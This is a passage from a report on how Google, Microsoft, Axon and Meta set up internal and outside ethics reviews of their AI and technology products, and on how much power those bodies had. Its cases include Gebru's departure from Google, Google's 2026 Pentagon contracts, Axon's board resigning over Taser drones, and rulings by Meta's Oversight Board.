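3. A council of senior executives decides the hardest cases, including any that affect several products.

A review could end in approval, approval with changes, or a decision to hold the product back. Google had carried out more than 100 reviews by the end of 2018, and most of the proposals passed. It held back a general-purpose face recognition service for other companies to build on. Despite concern that lip-reading software might be used for surveillance, Google went ahead with research on it after the researchers explained its limits and its benefits for disabled people.

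Reuters reported other refusals in 2021. A committee in Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend to, because the system might repeat past discrimination. Google had also blocked features that claimed to read people's emotions.

The face recognition decision is the most persuasive of these, because Google gave up sales that it could see Amazon and Microsoft making with similar services. But outside pressure also influenced the decision. Civil liberties groups had spent that summer attacking Amazon for selling face recognition to the police, so the reviewers knew that Google would get bad press if it sold the technology too.

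The review also had less independence than any of the outside bodies. Executives appointed the reviewers and decided the hard cases, and Google chose which outcomes to describe publicly. In early 2023, Google was hurrying to release Bard, its answer to ChatGPT. According to the New York Times, two reviewers recommended against the release because the chatbot produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. Jen Gennai, who led the responsible innovation team, then removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks, the newspaper reported. Gennai told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added some risks. She said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead.

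Google released Bard that March as a limited experiment, and said the internal debate was one reason for the limits. But even by Gennai's account, Google was in more of a hurry to launch Bard than any other product, and had taken the release decision away from its reviewers.

### Timnit Gebru's departure

The Bard reviewers were assessing a product. Two years earlier, Google had a dispute with one of its ethics researchers over an academic paper. That paper went through a separate process, which checks what staff may publish.

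Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team and was well known for her research on racial and gender bias. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she joined Google after two of its research leaders, Samy Bengio and Jeff Dean, suggested it at a workshop in 2017. In 2020 she and several colleagues, with the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind that now runs chatbots. They discussed the energy used in training, the biases the models absorb from internet text, and how easily people mistake fluent output for understanding.

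Both sides agree that managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. In an email to staff, Dean wrote that the authors had submitted it only a day before their deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. He said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and did not meet Google's bar for publication. By his account, Gebru then set conditions for staying, including that Google name everyone who had given feedback, and Google respected her decision to resign.

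Gebru said that she had not resigned. She had asked for an explanation and a proper discussion, and offered to agree on a leaving date after her holiday if Google refused. Google ended her employment immediately, citing an email to a group of colleagues in which she had criticised its record on diversity. Other Google researchers said that reviewers often approved papers at short notice, and normally checked them for confidential material rather than judging how well they covered the literature.

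Whether she resigned or Google fired her depends on how one reads her conditional offer to leave, which Google immediately treated as final. Even if the objections to the paper were correct, they would still have been an odd reason to stop it, because academic reviewers at the conference would have judged the same things. Reuters reported later that month that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics that year and had asked authors in at least three cases not to cast its technology in a negative light. Google also had a clear interest in the subject, since it was already using language models in its search engine.

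By that Friday more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed a letter supporting Gebru, according to Fortune (2020). Pichai apologised for how the episode had made some employees feel and promised to look into it. In February 2021 Google announced new procedures for sensitive departures and tied some executives' pay to diversity goals. It also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. Her lawyers and supporters said she had been gathering evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

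Public exposure led Google to apologize and adopt some new procedures, but neither woman got her job back. After December 2020, everyone on the team knew that an ethics researcher inside a company could publish criticism of its products only if her managers allowed it.

### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its principles the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, announced the new version in a blog post. They wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead in it, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to protect people and support national security.

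In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also says it will develop AI where the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, a test that now applies to everything, including weapons. In 2018, Google applied a similar test to technology that might cause overall harm, but listed weapons among the things it would not build.

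There are reasonable arguments for this change. Since 2018, the war in Ukraine in particular had convinced many engineers that a democracy might need better weapons, and a company can honestly conclude that an old rule was wrong. But a fixed rule is most useful when the people bound by it badly want an exception, and the executives who wanted more freedom could delete this one without asking anyone. No scandal or outside finding had forced the change. The review committees could apply only the principles the executives gave them, so deleting the list also removed the strictest part of their job.

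Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over the company's military work, reports in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Hassabis later told staff the principles had not changed. Turner answers that removing two prohibitions is obviously a change, and he is right that the text changed. Hassabis may have meant that Google's reviewers still weighed the same harms, but outsiders could have checked that only if he had published the reviewers' decisions.

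### Google's military work in 2026

In January 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build software that would let a commander direct swarms of drones by voice. Later stages would include sharing information about targets. Google submitted its proposal on 25 January and told the Pentagon on 11 February that it was withdrawing, according to 김's *구글, 미 국방부 드론 기술 개발 경쟁 프로그램서 자진 철회*, a Korean summary of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI, Palantir and xAI remained in the contest.

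Bloomberg saw records indicating that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*, but Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson said the company preferred projects where its models were most effective and assessed hundreds of public-sector projects a year. The spokesperson did not answer questions about the ethics review, according to CNews' Russian-language summary, *Google отказалась от создания системы голосового управления роем БПЛА по заказу Пентагона* (2026).

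If the records mean what they seem to, this is the clearest case of Google's internal review stopping something valuable before the public knew about it. The work had been going well, and some of the staff who had worked on the proposal were disappointed. Strangely, Google did not want the credit, perhaps because it did not want to tell the Pentagon that it had ethical objections while it was negotiating a much larger deal.

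That deal concerned the use of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, for classified work. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. When Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google otherwise couldn't detect or stop harmful uses, according to Financial Express's *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026).

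News of a signed agreement came out around the same day. It reportedly covers any lawful government purpose and gives Google no veto over how the government uses the models. Google said it remained committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. According to Turner, the contract contains much the same language, but only as a non-binding "should not". EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, named Google among eight companies with agreements for its classified networks.

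The two decisions are more consistent than they first appear. The drone contest included a product description, so reviewers could ask what the product was for. A contract for any lawful purpose specifies no particular use, and because the work is classified, Google is unlikely to learn about the uses later. Turner argues that Google can't weigh a project's benefits against its harms without knowing what the project is.

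#### An employee's proposal for a review body

Turner had spent the months before the agreement trying to fix this. With help from specialists in military and surveillance law, he wrote a 25-page proposal that included contract terms and a seven-member review body. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, would choose most of the members, and the cloud business would get two seats. The body could delay a contract by up to ten days but otherwise could only advise. If Dean and Pichai overrode its advice, the override would appear in an annual report to all the company's AI staff, and the two men could not dissolve the body without disclosing which problems remained unresolved.

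About 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to resist a bad deal, and Dean had publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. At lunch with Turner, Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal, and Turner says they never did. Turner also reports that Hassabis doubted that governance boards in general would do the right thing "when it came to the crunch". Hassabis preferred to be involved in the decisions himself.

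This is one participant's account, and the people he criticises may have done things he never saw. But Hassabis had once tried to get DeepMind a more independent board, so his doubts are more than an excuse. The weakness in his position is that an executive who takes part in the decisions faces the same pressure as a board, and nobody reports how he voted.

Turner's campaign had some effect. The New York Times reported in a March article, which he quotes, that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because of the Maven protest eight years earlier and the court brief. They feared the company might back out again. That was more influence than the outside council ever had, but it did not stop the contract.

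Several people left afterwards. Collins reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026) that a Google director resigned in June over the military contracts and said that management had lost its moral compass. Dean left that summer, though nothing public shows that the Pentagon deal was the reason. Biddle reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) that Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind staff who had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

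The threat of losing staff helped end Google's work on Maven in 2018. Google signed the 2026 deal despite the same threat, probably because it was worth more and the government had just punished a competitor for refusing.

### Microsoft's committees

Microsoft set up its Aether committee in 2017, before Google had published any AI principles. The name stands for "AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research". Its members are senior researchers, engineers and lawyers from across the company. They advise the leadership and study particular problems in working groups.

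Eric Horvitz, one of Microsoft's most senior researchers and a leader of the committee, told an audience in April 2018 that its advice had cost the company significant sales. In other cases, he said, Microsoft had written limits into the contract, such as a ban on using the product for face recognition. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported his remarks. He did not name any customers, so his claims are impossible to check.

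In 2019 Microsoft added an Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules and runs a review of "sensitive uses". Employees have to report a project to the office if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to a loan or a job; cause physical or psychological injury; or threaten human rights. The office then examines the project and may attach conditions or advise against it. Specialists and senior executives get involved in the harder cases. Microsoft said in 2024 that the office had received more than 900 such reports since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. The company did not say how many had ended in a refusal.

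In April 2019, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described some of the company's decisions about supplying face recognition, Reuters reported. A California police agency had wanted it in officers' cars and body cameras to scan everyone they stopped. Microsoft refused because the software made more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities, and innocent people would have been held for questioning. It also refused to put face recognition on cameras throughout the capital of a country that the monitoring group Freedom House did not consider free. It did supply an American prison, where it thought the use would be limited.

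These refusals sound like what a good review committee would recommend, and Microsoft gave up money in each case. But the public learned about them from an executive who was campaigning for laws on face recognition and who picked the examples. Microsoft kept selling to other police forces whose requests were less extreme. It announced only in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd and a day after Amazon paused its own sales to police, that it would not sell face recognition to any American police department until there was a national law.

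The internal process probably deserves more of the credit for Microsoft's 2022 decision to withdraw software that was supposed to infer people's emotions from their faces. Researchers had criticised such products for years, but no particular scandal preceded the announcement. Natasha Crampton, who runs the Office of Responsible AI, said experts inside and outside the company had pointed to the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are.

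#### The ethics and society team

Microsoft also had an ethics and society team, whose designers and engineers helped product groups turn the company's principles into features. It had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to seven, and Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023 as part of a round of 10,000 job cuts.

The newsletter Platformer, which broke the story, obtained a recording of the meeting about the reorganisation. In it, a Microsoft vice president told the team that the company's top executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and was putting OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine. The team had warned in a memo that a planned image generator could hurt artists by copying their styles, and suggested stopping users from naming living artists in their requests. Former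 members told Platformer that Microsoft had launched a test version without adopting the team's proposals. Microsoft said it had changed the product to address the concerns.

Microsoft responded to the wider criticism by saying that Aether and the Office of Responsible AI still existed, and that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI overall. This may well be true. The remaining reviewers could still examine a product and set conditions for it, but the engineers had lost colleagues who could help them work out how to meet those conditions. They lost this help just as Microsoft's AI products were reaching far more people.

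#### The Israeli surveillance archive

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe. The Guardian's sources said officers had used the archive to choose bombing targets in Gaza.

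After more than a year of employee protests, Microsoft had already announced in May that an internal review and an outside firm had examined its work for the Israeli military and found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI products to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The August article contained information that the review had missed, and nine days later Microsoft ordered a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling.

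On 25 September Smith announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore cut off a set of cloud storage and AI services to a unit within the ministry. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not allow customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians and applies this rule everywhere. Microsoft's other contracts with the Israeli military continued. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had apparently already moved the archive out of the Netherlands by then.

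Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and acknowledged that its journalists had information Microsoft could not get. The company had promised not to read its customers' data, so both reviews had to rely on Microsoft's own business records, emails and contracts. The promise is sensible because few hospitals or governments would use a cloud service whose owner read their files. But sensitive-uses reviewers can therefore assess a customer's stated plans, while the company depends on others to find out if the customer departs from them.

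It is hard to argue that Microsoft's committees caused the withdrawal. The rule against mass surveillance existed beforehand and gave Smith a reason to act once he had the facts. The journalists' sources supplied those facts, and the protests, which included a sit-in in Smith's office that August, made them much harder to ignore. In November Smith told employees that Microsoft would strengthen the human rights checks it made before signing contracts and add a way for staff to report concerns about how customers were using its technology.

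## Axon: an outside board that published its advice and resigned

Axon, an Arizona company, makes the Taser, an electric weapon that about 94% of American police agencies issue to their officers. It is also the country's largest producer of body-worn cameras. In 2018, as it was building AI into its products, Axon set up an outside board to advise it on ethics. The board worked for four years, saw products before the public did and published reports, whereas Google's outside council never met. Most of the Axon board's members then resigned and explained why, so outsiders can compare much of the board's advice with what the company did.

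### The board's terms

The board's job was to advise Axon, "not to formally approve particular products", according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Axon picked the first members, who then suggested and approved others. By June 2019 the board had 11 members, with backgrounds in computer science, privacy, civil liberties and policing.

Most of the civil rights advocates Axon invited declined. In April 2018 more than 40 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, wrote to the new board. They argued that live face recognition on body cameras was unethical whatever the safeguards, and that a review would not be legitimate unless it centred on people from heavily policed communities.

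Some advocates also objected to signing a confidentiality agreement, but the board's members signed one. It covered products in development until Axon made them public, and members had to keep quiet about any product Axon abandoned. In return, they could ask engineers and product managers detailed questions. According to the first report, Axon had never failed to answer a request for information.

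Axon paid each member directly: $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of the two full meetings, though some refused the money or gave it away. Axon also paid $20,000 towards the costs of the Policing Project, a centre at New York University that drew up the board's agendas and helped write its report. Barry Friedman, the law professor who ran the centre, sat on the board and later chaired it.

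At its first meeting, the board established operating principles in the form of promises by Axon. Axon would let the board discuss any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, and would consult it before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. It would also explain how its algorithms worked, what data it had trained them on and what it had done about bias. The board had no way to enforce these promises, but employees who thought Axon was breaking them could complain to a designated manager or a board member.

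Judged by the six questions that apply to any such body, the board did well on information and reasonably well on publication, but it had no power to make decisions. It also took a while to work properly. Axon filled much of the first two meetings with product presentations, partly because it was trying so hard to keep its promises, so the members had little time to talk to each other. They learned about one project only shortly before the meeting where they were supposed to discuss it. After they complained, Axon began sending briefings and short videos in advance.

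### Face recognition and licence plates

The board first took up face matching, in which software compares a face with a database of known people. In June 2019 it concluded that face matching was too unreliable for body cameras and made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products. The board supported Axon's work on software that only detects faces, which police could use to blur them before releasing footage.

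The board was willing to reconsider face recognition if the technology became far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. Even then, the board thought no city or state should adopt it without an open, democratic decision.

Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, agreed that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", according to Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. Axon gave up less than this suggests, because it had told the board that none of its staff were working on adding face matching to a product. Still, Axon was the largest American maker of body cameras, and it had publicly turned down a feature that others were already discussing.

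The board's second report, in October 2019, dealt with cameras that read licence plates and can record where drivers go. According to *Axon Ethics Board* (2019), a summary by the privacy group EPIC, the board recommended that the public have a say before police start using the cameras, and that an alert alone should not justify stopping a car. The ALI Adviser's *As Axon Eyes Entry into ALPR Market* describes the report as a call for regulation of the whole industry. Axon was preparing to sell plate readers itself, and the board did not dissuade it, but members later credited the company with promoting legislation to control their use.

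Axon also gave employees training on unconscious bias and set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* recounts that Axon withdrew a new software tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected. The withdrawal is probably better evidence of the board's influence than the face recognition pledge, because the tool already existed.

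Much less is public about the advice Axon rejected. The members said in 2022 that Axon had rejected their advice "on some prior occasions" but gave no examples. One long-running disagreement on record was about how police used Axon's products. In early meetings, Axon said it could not dictate that use or feasibly watch for misuse. The board replied that Axon already controlled some aspects of it, and urged the company to design products that police could not easily abuse. By 2019 the members felt that Axon was listening, but they were still waiting to see what it would do.

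### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, its plan to develop a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes more than a year of work on the project. The board considered only the use it found most persuasive. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer facing an armed person often can't get close enough to use one and may fire a gun instead. A drone could carry the Taser closer and perhaps save that person's life.

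The board began by designing the safest trial it could. A human would have to make every decision to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing was within the rules. Police would need permission from elected legislators before using the drone, and the public would later see video of each incident. Axon could disable the drones of any customer that misused them.

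Axon also agreed to fund a review of research on whether Tasers lead police to use force more often. Most existing studies could not answer the question, and the three that addressed it had conflicting results. After Chicago's police received Tasers, their overall use of force rose by 10% with no fall in shootings. Their use of force later declined when Axon changed its training materials. A British study found a 23% rise, but the officers who got Tasers first may have been more aggressive to begin with. In a training exercise in Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but they knew they were in no danger.

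In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against even this limited trial. The four in favour pointed out that American police were shooting dead more than 1,000 people a year, and thought the safeguards were strong enough for a test in a few cities. The other eight accepted that the drone might save lives, but doubted that the safeguards would work in real police departments. The board had designed its trial for an ideal department, and the United States has about 18,000 departments. They don't always enforce their own policies, and officers fired by one often find work at another. If the trial succeeded, Axon would want to sell the drone much more widely.

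Members on both sides acknowledged that it was a difficult decision.

 

On 24 May a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It suggested keeping them behind covers in school ceilings. During an attack, a remote operator would use cameras around the building to fly one to the shooter. Axon expected to have a working demonstration the following year.

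The board had mentioned school shootings only briefly and had never evaluated this use. It had also warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance, which the new plan depended on. Axon told the members shortly before the announcement, and they objected strongly. Friedman later said he had "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the board, according to NCJA, an association of criminal justice agencies.

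### Nine resignations and a pause

Nine members resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role was only advisory, but they could not accept that Axon had rushed ahead without the consultation it had promised, in a way that many of them thought took advantage of recent shootings. They also thought the drone had no realistic chance of stopping a mass shooting. Friedman and colleagues later explained that gunmen often wear body armour, which can make a Taser ineffective, and that Axon had conceded that every door would need an opening for the drone.

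Accounts of the board's size vary. Some give 11 members, the number in 2019, and Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives 13. The resignation statement records a vote of eight to four, a total of 12, and the former members' later report also gives 12.

Smith defended the drone by arguing that the country kept having the same fruitless debates after each shooting and needed new solutions, AI News' *Axon AI ethics board resign taser drone announcement* (2022) reports. He compared the drones to fire sprinklers, which prevent a disaster or at least limit it, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Axon said it had meant the announcement to start a conversation. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* quotes a statement in which Smith also called it unfortunate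 that members had left before the company "heard or had a chance to address their technical questions".

This defence has some merit, because Axon had only announced a plan and was at least a year from having anything to sell, which gave the public time to object. But Axon had promised to let the board discuss risky technology while the company was still considering it. The distant date also weakens the argument from urgency, as Friedman pointed out when he asked why Axon could not wait. Smith's complaint about unheard questions reverses the order of events, since Axon went public before the board could explain its vote.

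Axon paused the project as the resignations became public, and the board disbanded soon after. In January 2023 the nine former members published their reasons for opposing the trial. Their confidentiality agreement allowed this only because Axon had already disclosed the drone. Axon had earlier agreed to a public report on the board's decision. If it had neither agreed to that report nor announced the drone, the members could have resigned but could not have said why.

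### The new council and the Edmonton trial

Axon now has an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council. In its standard description, which appears in *Grande Prairie Police Service Becomes First Agency in Canada*, the company calls the council independent and says it "guides the ethical, inclusive, and accountable design" of products. Like the old board, the council is advisory. But the old board also had published terms that required Axon to give it information and consult it early, and it issued reports under its own name. Axon's description of the council mentions no such terms or reports, so it gives the public no reason to think the council could object as openly as the old board did.

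In December 2025 Axon returned to face recognition, the subject of the old board's first report. Police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras equipped with the technology. Up to 50 officers wore them, according to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). When an officer started recording, the software compared faces on camera with police photographs. The officers received no alerts, and specially trained colleagues checked possible matches later.

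The watch lists held 6,341 people whom the police had flagged, for example as violent or likely to escape, and 724 with warrants for serious crimes, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. Friedman, who objected to the trial, told the AP that Axon should publish its evaluations and show that the technology had improved since 2019. He did not oppose trials in general, but thought that legislators should debate this one first and that neither the police nor a vendor should decide alone.

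Smith answered that the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. He said face recognition had become significantly more accurate, and that testing it outside the United States would show what safeguards it needed. Axon added that a person would review every match, but acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

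The trial did not strictly break Axon's 2019 promise, which applied only "at this time". But on the public evidence, Axon has not met the board's conditions for reconsidering. The company says accuracy has improved but has not released the results that would prove it, and its own statement suggests that the software still doesn't work equally well for everyone. The trial also went ahead without the open, democratic decision the board had wanted. Edmonton's police commission, the civilian body that oversees the force, reviewed the plan in September without objecting, but the public heard about it only the day before the trial began.

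Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy risk assessment on the day of the announcement. Her office warned that it had not approved the trial, and the police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need permission. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* describes that dispute and identifies the software's supplier as Corsight, an Israeli company that Axon had declined to name. It also reports that a fault stopped the matching for a week and that the police asked for three more weeks in January.

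Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the commissioner was still reviewing the project and the police had not yet reported on the results. In Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto lab, called the project probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada. The commission's chair said he expected the police report before any further action.

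### Resignation as a sanction

The resignations quickly led to a pause in the drone plan, but they probably weren't the only cause, because many other people were attacking the plan that week. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director was one of the nine who resigned, thanked the public as well as the board and described the plan as thwarted "for now".

That caution was justified, because by January 2023, about seven months later, Smith was again trying to persuade teachers, policymakers and the public to accept armed drones. In September 2023, The Markup reported that Axon had bought a maker of military drones. The purchase shows that Axon was still interested in drones, though it does not amount to reviving the Taser drone.

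Axon followed the board's advice on face recognition for much longer, from June 2019 until December 2025, even though there was no board to defend it for more than three of those years. Axon had other reasons to wait, since the technology was flawed and the public disliked it. Motorola, its closest competitor, also says it can put face recognition on body cameras but has chosen not to use it to identify people proactively. Even so, the board's recommendation, which Axon had publicly accepted, did more to delay a product than the protest that embarrassed the company.

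The members could hardly have stayed after Axon bypassed them on the most controversial product they had ever considered. By remaining, they would have lent their names to whatever the company announced next. But they could resign only once, and they lost their access to the company when they did. Friedman could question Axon's engineers directly about face recognition while he was on the board, but in 2025 he had to ask for the company's test results through a news agency.

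## Meta's Oversight Board: binding decisions within a narrow remit

Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore a post or take it down, and Meta has promised to comply, whereas Axon's advisers could only object and resign. The board handles disputes about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It took its first cases in October 2020, when the company was still called Facebook.

### Why Facebook gave up some decisions

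By 2018 Facebook was facing several controversies. Russian accounts had used it to spread false material before the 2016 American election. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users without their consent. In Myanmar, Facebook had failed to deal with hate speech that contributed to violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Users also complained that Facebook removed satire, art and ordinary political argument under vague rules, and they often couldn't find out how to appeal. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's report on its first five years, gives most of these as reasons for the board's creation.

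People also worried about who was making the decisions. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, controlled a majority of the shareholders' votes, so nobody could overrule him on what more than two billion people could say. In April 2018 he suggested a structure "almost like a Supreme Court", according to Lawfare's *General Documents*, and he announced the board that November. When Facebook published the charter in 2019, he promised that rulings would bind the company "even if I or anyone at Facebook disagrees", according to The Verge Today's *Facebook’s ‘Supreme Court’ can overrule Zuckerberg, per new charter*. The board would also benefit him by taking some of the blame for decisions that were bound to anger somebody.

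### The trust and the members

Facebook promised $130 million to a trust, which owns a separate company that pays the board's members and employs its staff. Thomas, Duda and Maurer (2019), in *Independence With a Purpose*, call this a "rather creative" use of Delaware's law on purpose trusts. (Anthropic's trust has a similar legal form, but it elects company directors.)

The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take its money back if it dislikes a ruling. But under the trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2025), Meta has no general duty to add more. Meta also appoints the trustees, who are supposed to be independent, and they need its consent to change the agreement.

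Facebook chose the first co-chairs, who then picked the other founding members jointly with the company. The founding members included a former prime minister of Denmark, a former editor of the Guardian and a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. The board has since chosen new members by majority vote, and the trustees formally appoint them. Members serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. Under bylaws revised in June 2025 (Oversight Board, 2025), members can be removed only for breaching the code of conduct, and removal requires the votes of two-thirds of the other members and the trustees' approval. Schuett and colleagues recommended similar protection for any ethics board.

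### What the board can order

The charter published by the Oversight Board (2023) lets users appeal to the board once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals process. People who reported someone else's post can also appeal, and Meta can refer cases itself. A committee of board members picks the cases most likely to guide future decisions. In 2023, the board received about 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions.

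A panel that includes at least one member from the region concerned then examines the case. Meta must provide the information that the panel reasonably needs, and the users involved can submit statements. The panel judges Meta's decision by Meta's content rules and values, and pays particular attention to human rights norms on free expression. It tries to reach consensus but can decide by majority. Every member of the board normally sees the draft ruling, and a majority of the board can require a new panel to review the case.

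The panel can tell Meta to leave the post up, remove it or put a warning screen over it. The ruling binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. Meta must also consider whether it can feasibly apply the ruling to identical posts in similar contexts. Panels often add recommendations about Meta's rules or systems, which Meta may refuse, but it must respond publicly within 60 days. Meta can also ask the board for a policy advisory opinion, which is not binding either.

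The board's rulings are binding, but Meta describes its recommendations as input to the company's own policy process. The practical reason is that a ruling usually affects one post, while a new rule can affect billions of posts and take months of engineering. There is also a democratic objection to letting about 20 unelected people write speech rules for much of the world, though it applies equally to Meta's executives.

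Even Meta's promise to obey the board's rulings is softer in the trust agreement, where Meta commits only that it and its platforms "intend to follow" them.

### One case, from report to ruling

In November 2025 someone posted a video on Facebook that used AI to imitate a Scottish Labour councillor's face and voice. It falsely showed her accusing refugees as a group of sexual violence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Meta deve rimuovere il deepfake, l’Oversight Board ribalta la scelta*, an Italian account of the case, she and another person reported the video as bullying and harassment. Meta's automated systems did not prioritize it for human review, so it stayed up, even after an appeal.

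Meta re-examined the video only after the other person appealed to the board, and again decided to leave it up without a label. It argued that none of its trusted partner organisations had flagged the video, that the councillor was not standing in the May 2026 elections, and that the video might be satire and had drawn few reactions.

In September 2026, a majority of the board ruled that the video broke the rules on hate speech because it attacked refugees in general, and ordered Meta to remove it. A minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed opinions, and wanted a higher threshold for removing political speech. Most members also thought Meta should have labelled the video as high-risk AI content. The board agreed with Meta on bullying, since an elected politician gets less protection than a private person.

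Meta said it would take the video down, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026). It had 60 days to respond to the board's recommendations, which included using signs of AI manipulation to decide which reports to review first. The ruling came ten months after the video appeared, probably too late to help the councillor much. Using those signs to prioritize reports could help the next person in her position much sooner, but Meta is free to reject that recommendation.

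### Donald Trump's suspension

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol. Two weeks later it asked the board whether it had been right.

On 5 May the board upheld the suspension because Trump had praised people engaged in violence, but it ruled that Facebook could not make the suspension indefinite, which was a penalty its rules did not contain. The board gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty, and accused it of avoiding its responsibilities by inventing a vague punishment and then asking the board to resolve the case. In June Facebook set the suspension at two years, and Meta let Trump back in early 2023.

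The board was right that a company should not make up a penalty for one person, and a court might well have sent the case back too. But sending it back left Facebook's executives to decide how long to suspend a former president, the sort of decision Zuckerberg had said the company shouldn't make alone. The board had also asked Facebook 46 questions, and Facebook declined to answer seven, including some about whether its own features had made Trump's posts more visible.

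One of the board's recommendations had a longer effect. It asked for a protocol for handling crises, and Meta introduced one in August 2022.

### Cross-check

The Trump case also led to a dispute about the cross-check programme, which gives posts by influential users an extra review before Meta removes them. Facebook told the board about the programme only when asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation, and said that cross-check applied to a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal, using documents copied by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020 and had let some of them break the rules.

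The board said in October that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming". Facebook acknowledged that its wording could seem misleading and asked for an advisory opinion on the programme.

The board published that opinion in December 2022. It found that cross-check seemed to serve Meta's business interests more than its human rights commitments. Posts that broke the rules could stay up for days awaiting the extra review, during the period when most people would see them. The board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of them fully or partly, but refused to label the protected accounts publicly.

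Meta later told the board that it had cut the time to resolve 90% of cross-check reviews by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023. If that is right, the improvement is among the board's most valuable achievements, because it affected a whole system and the users Meta had most reason to please. But although the board had a right to information throughout, it needed a whistleblower and a newspaper to learn what to ask.

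### The altered video of President Biden

In February 2024 the board ruled on a video of Joe Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker on his adult granddaughter's chest. Someone had edited real footage so that he appeared to touch her inappropriately, and the caption called him a paedophile. The board agreed that Meta had followed its rules in leaving the video up, since they covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said.

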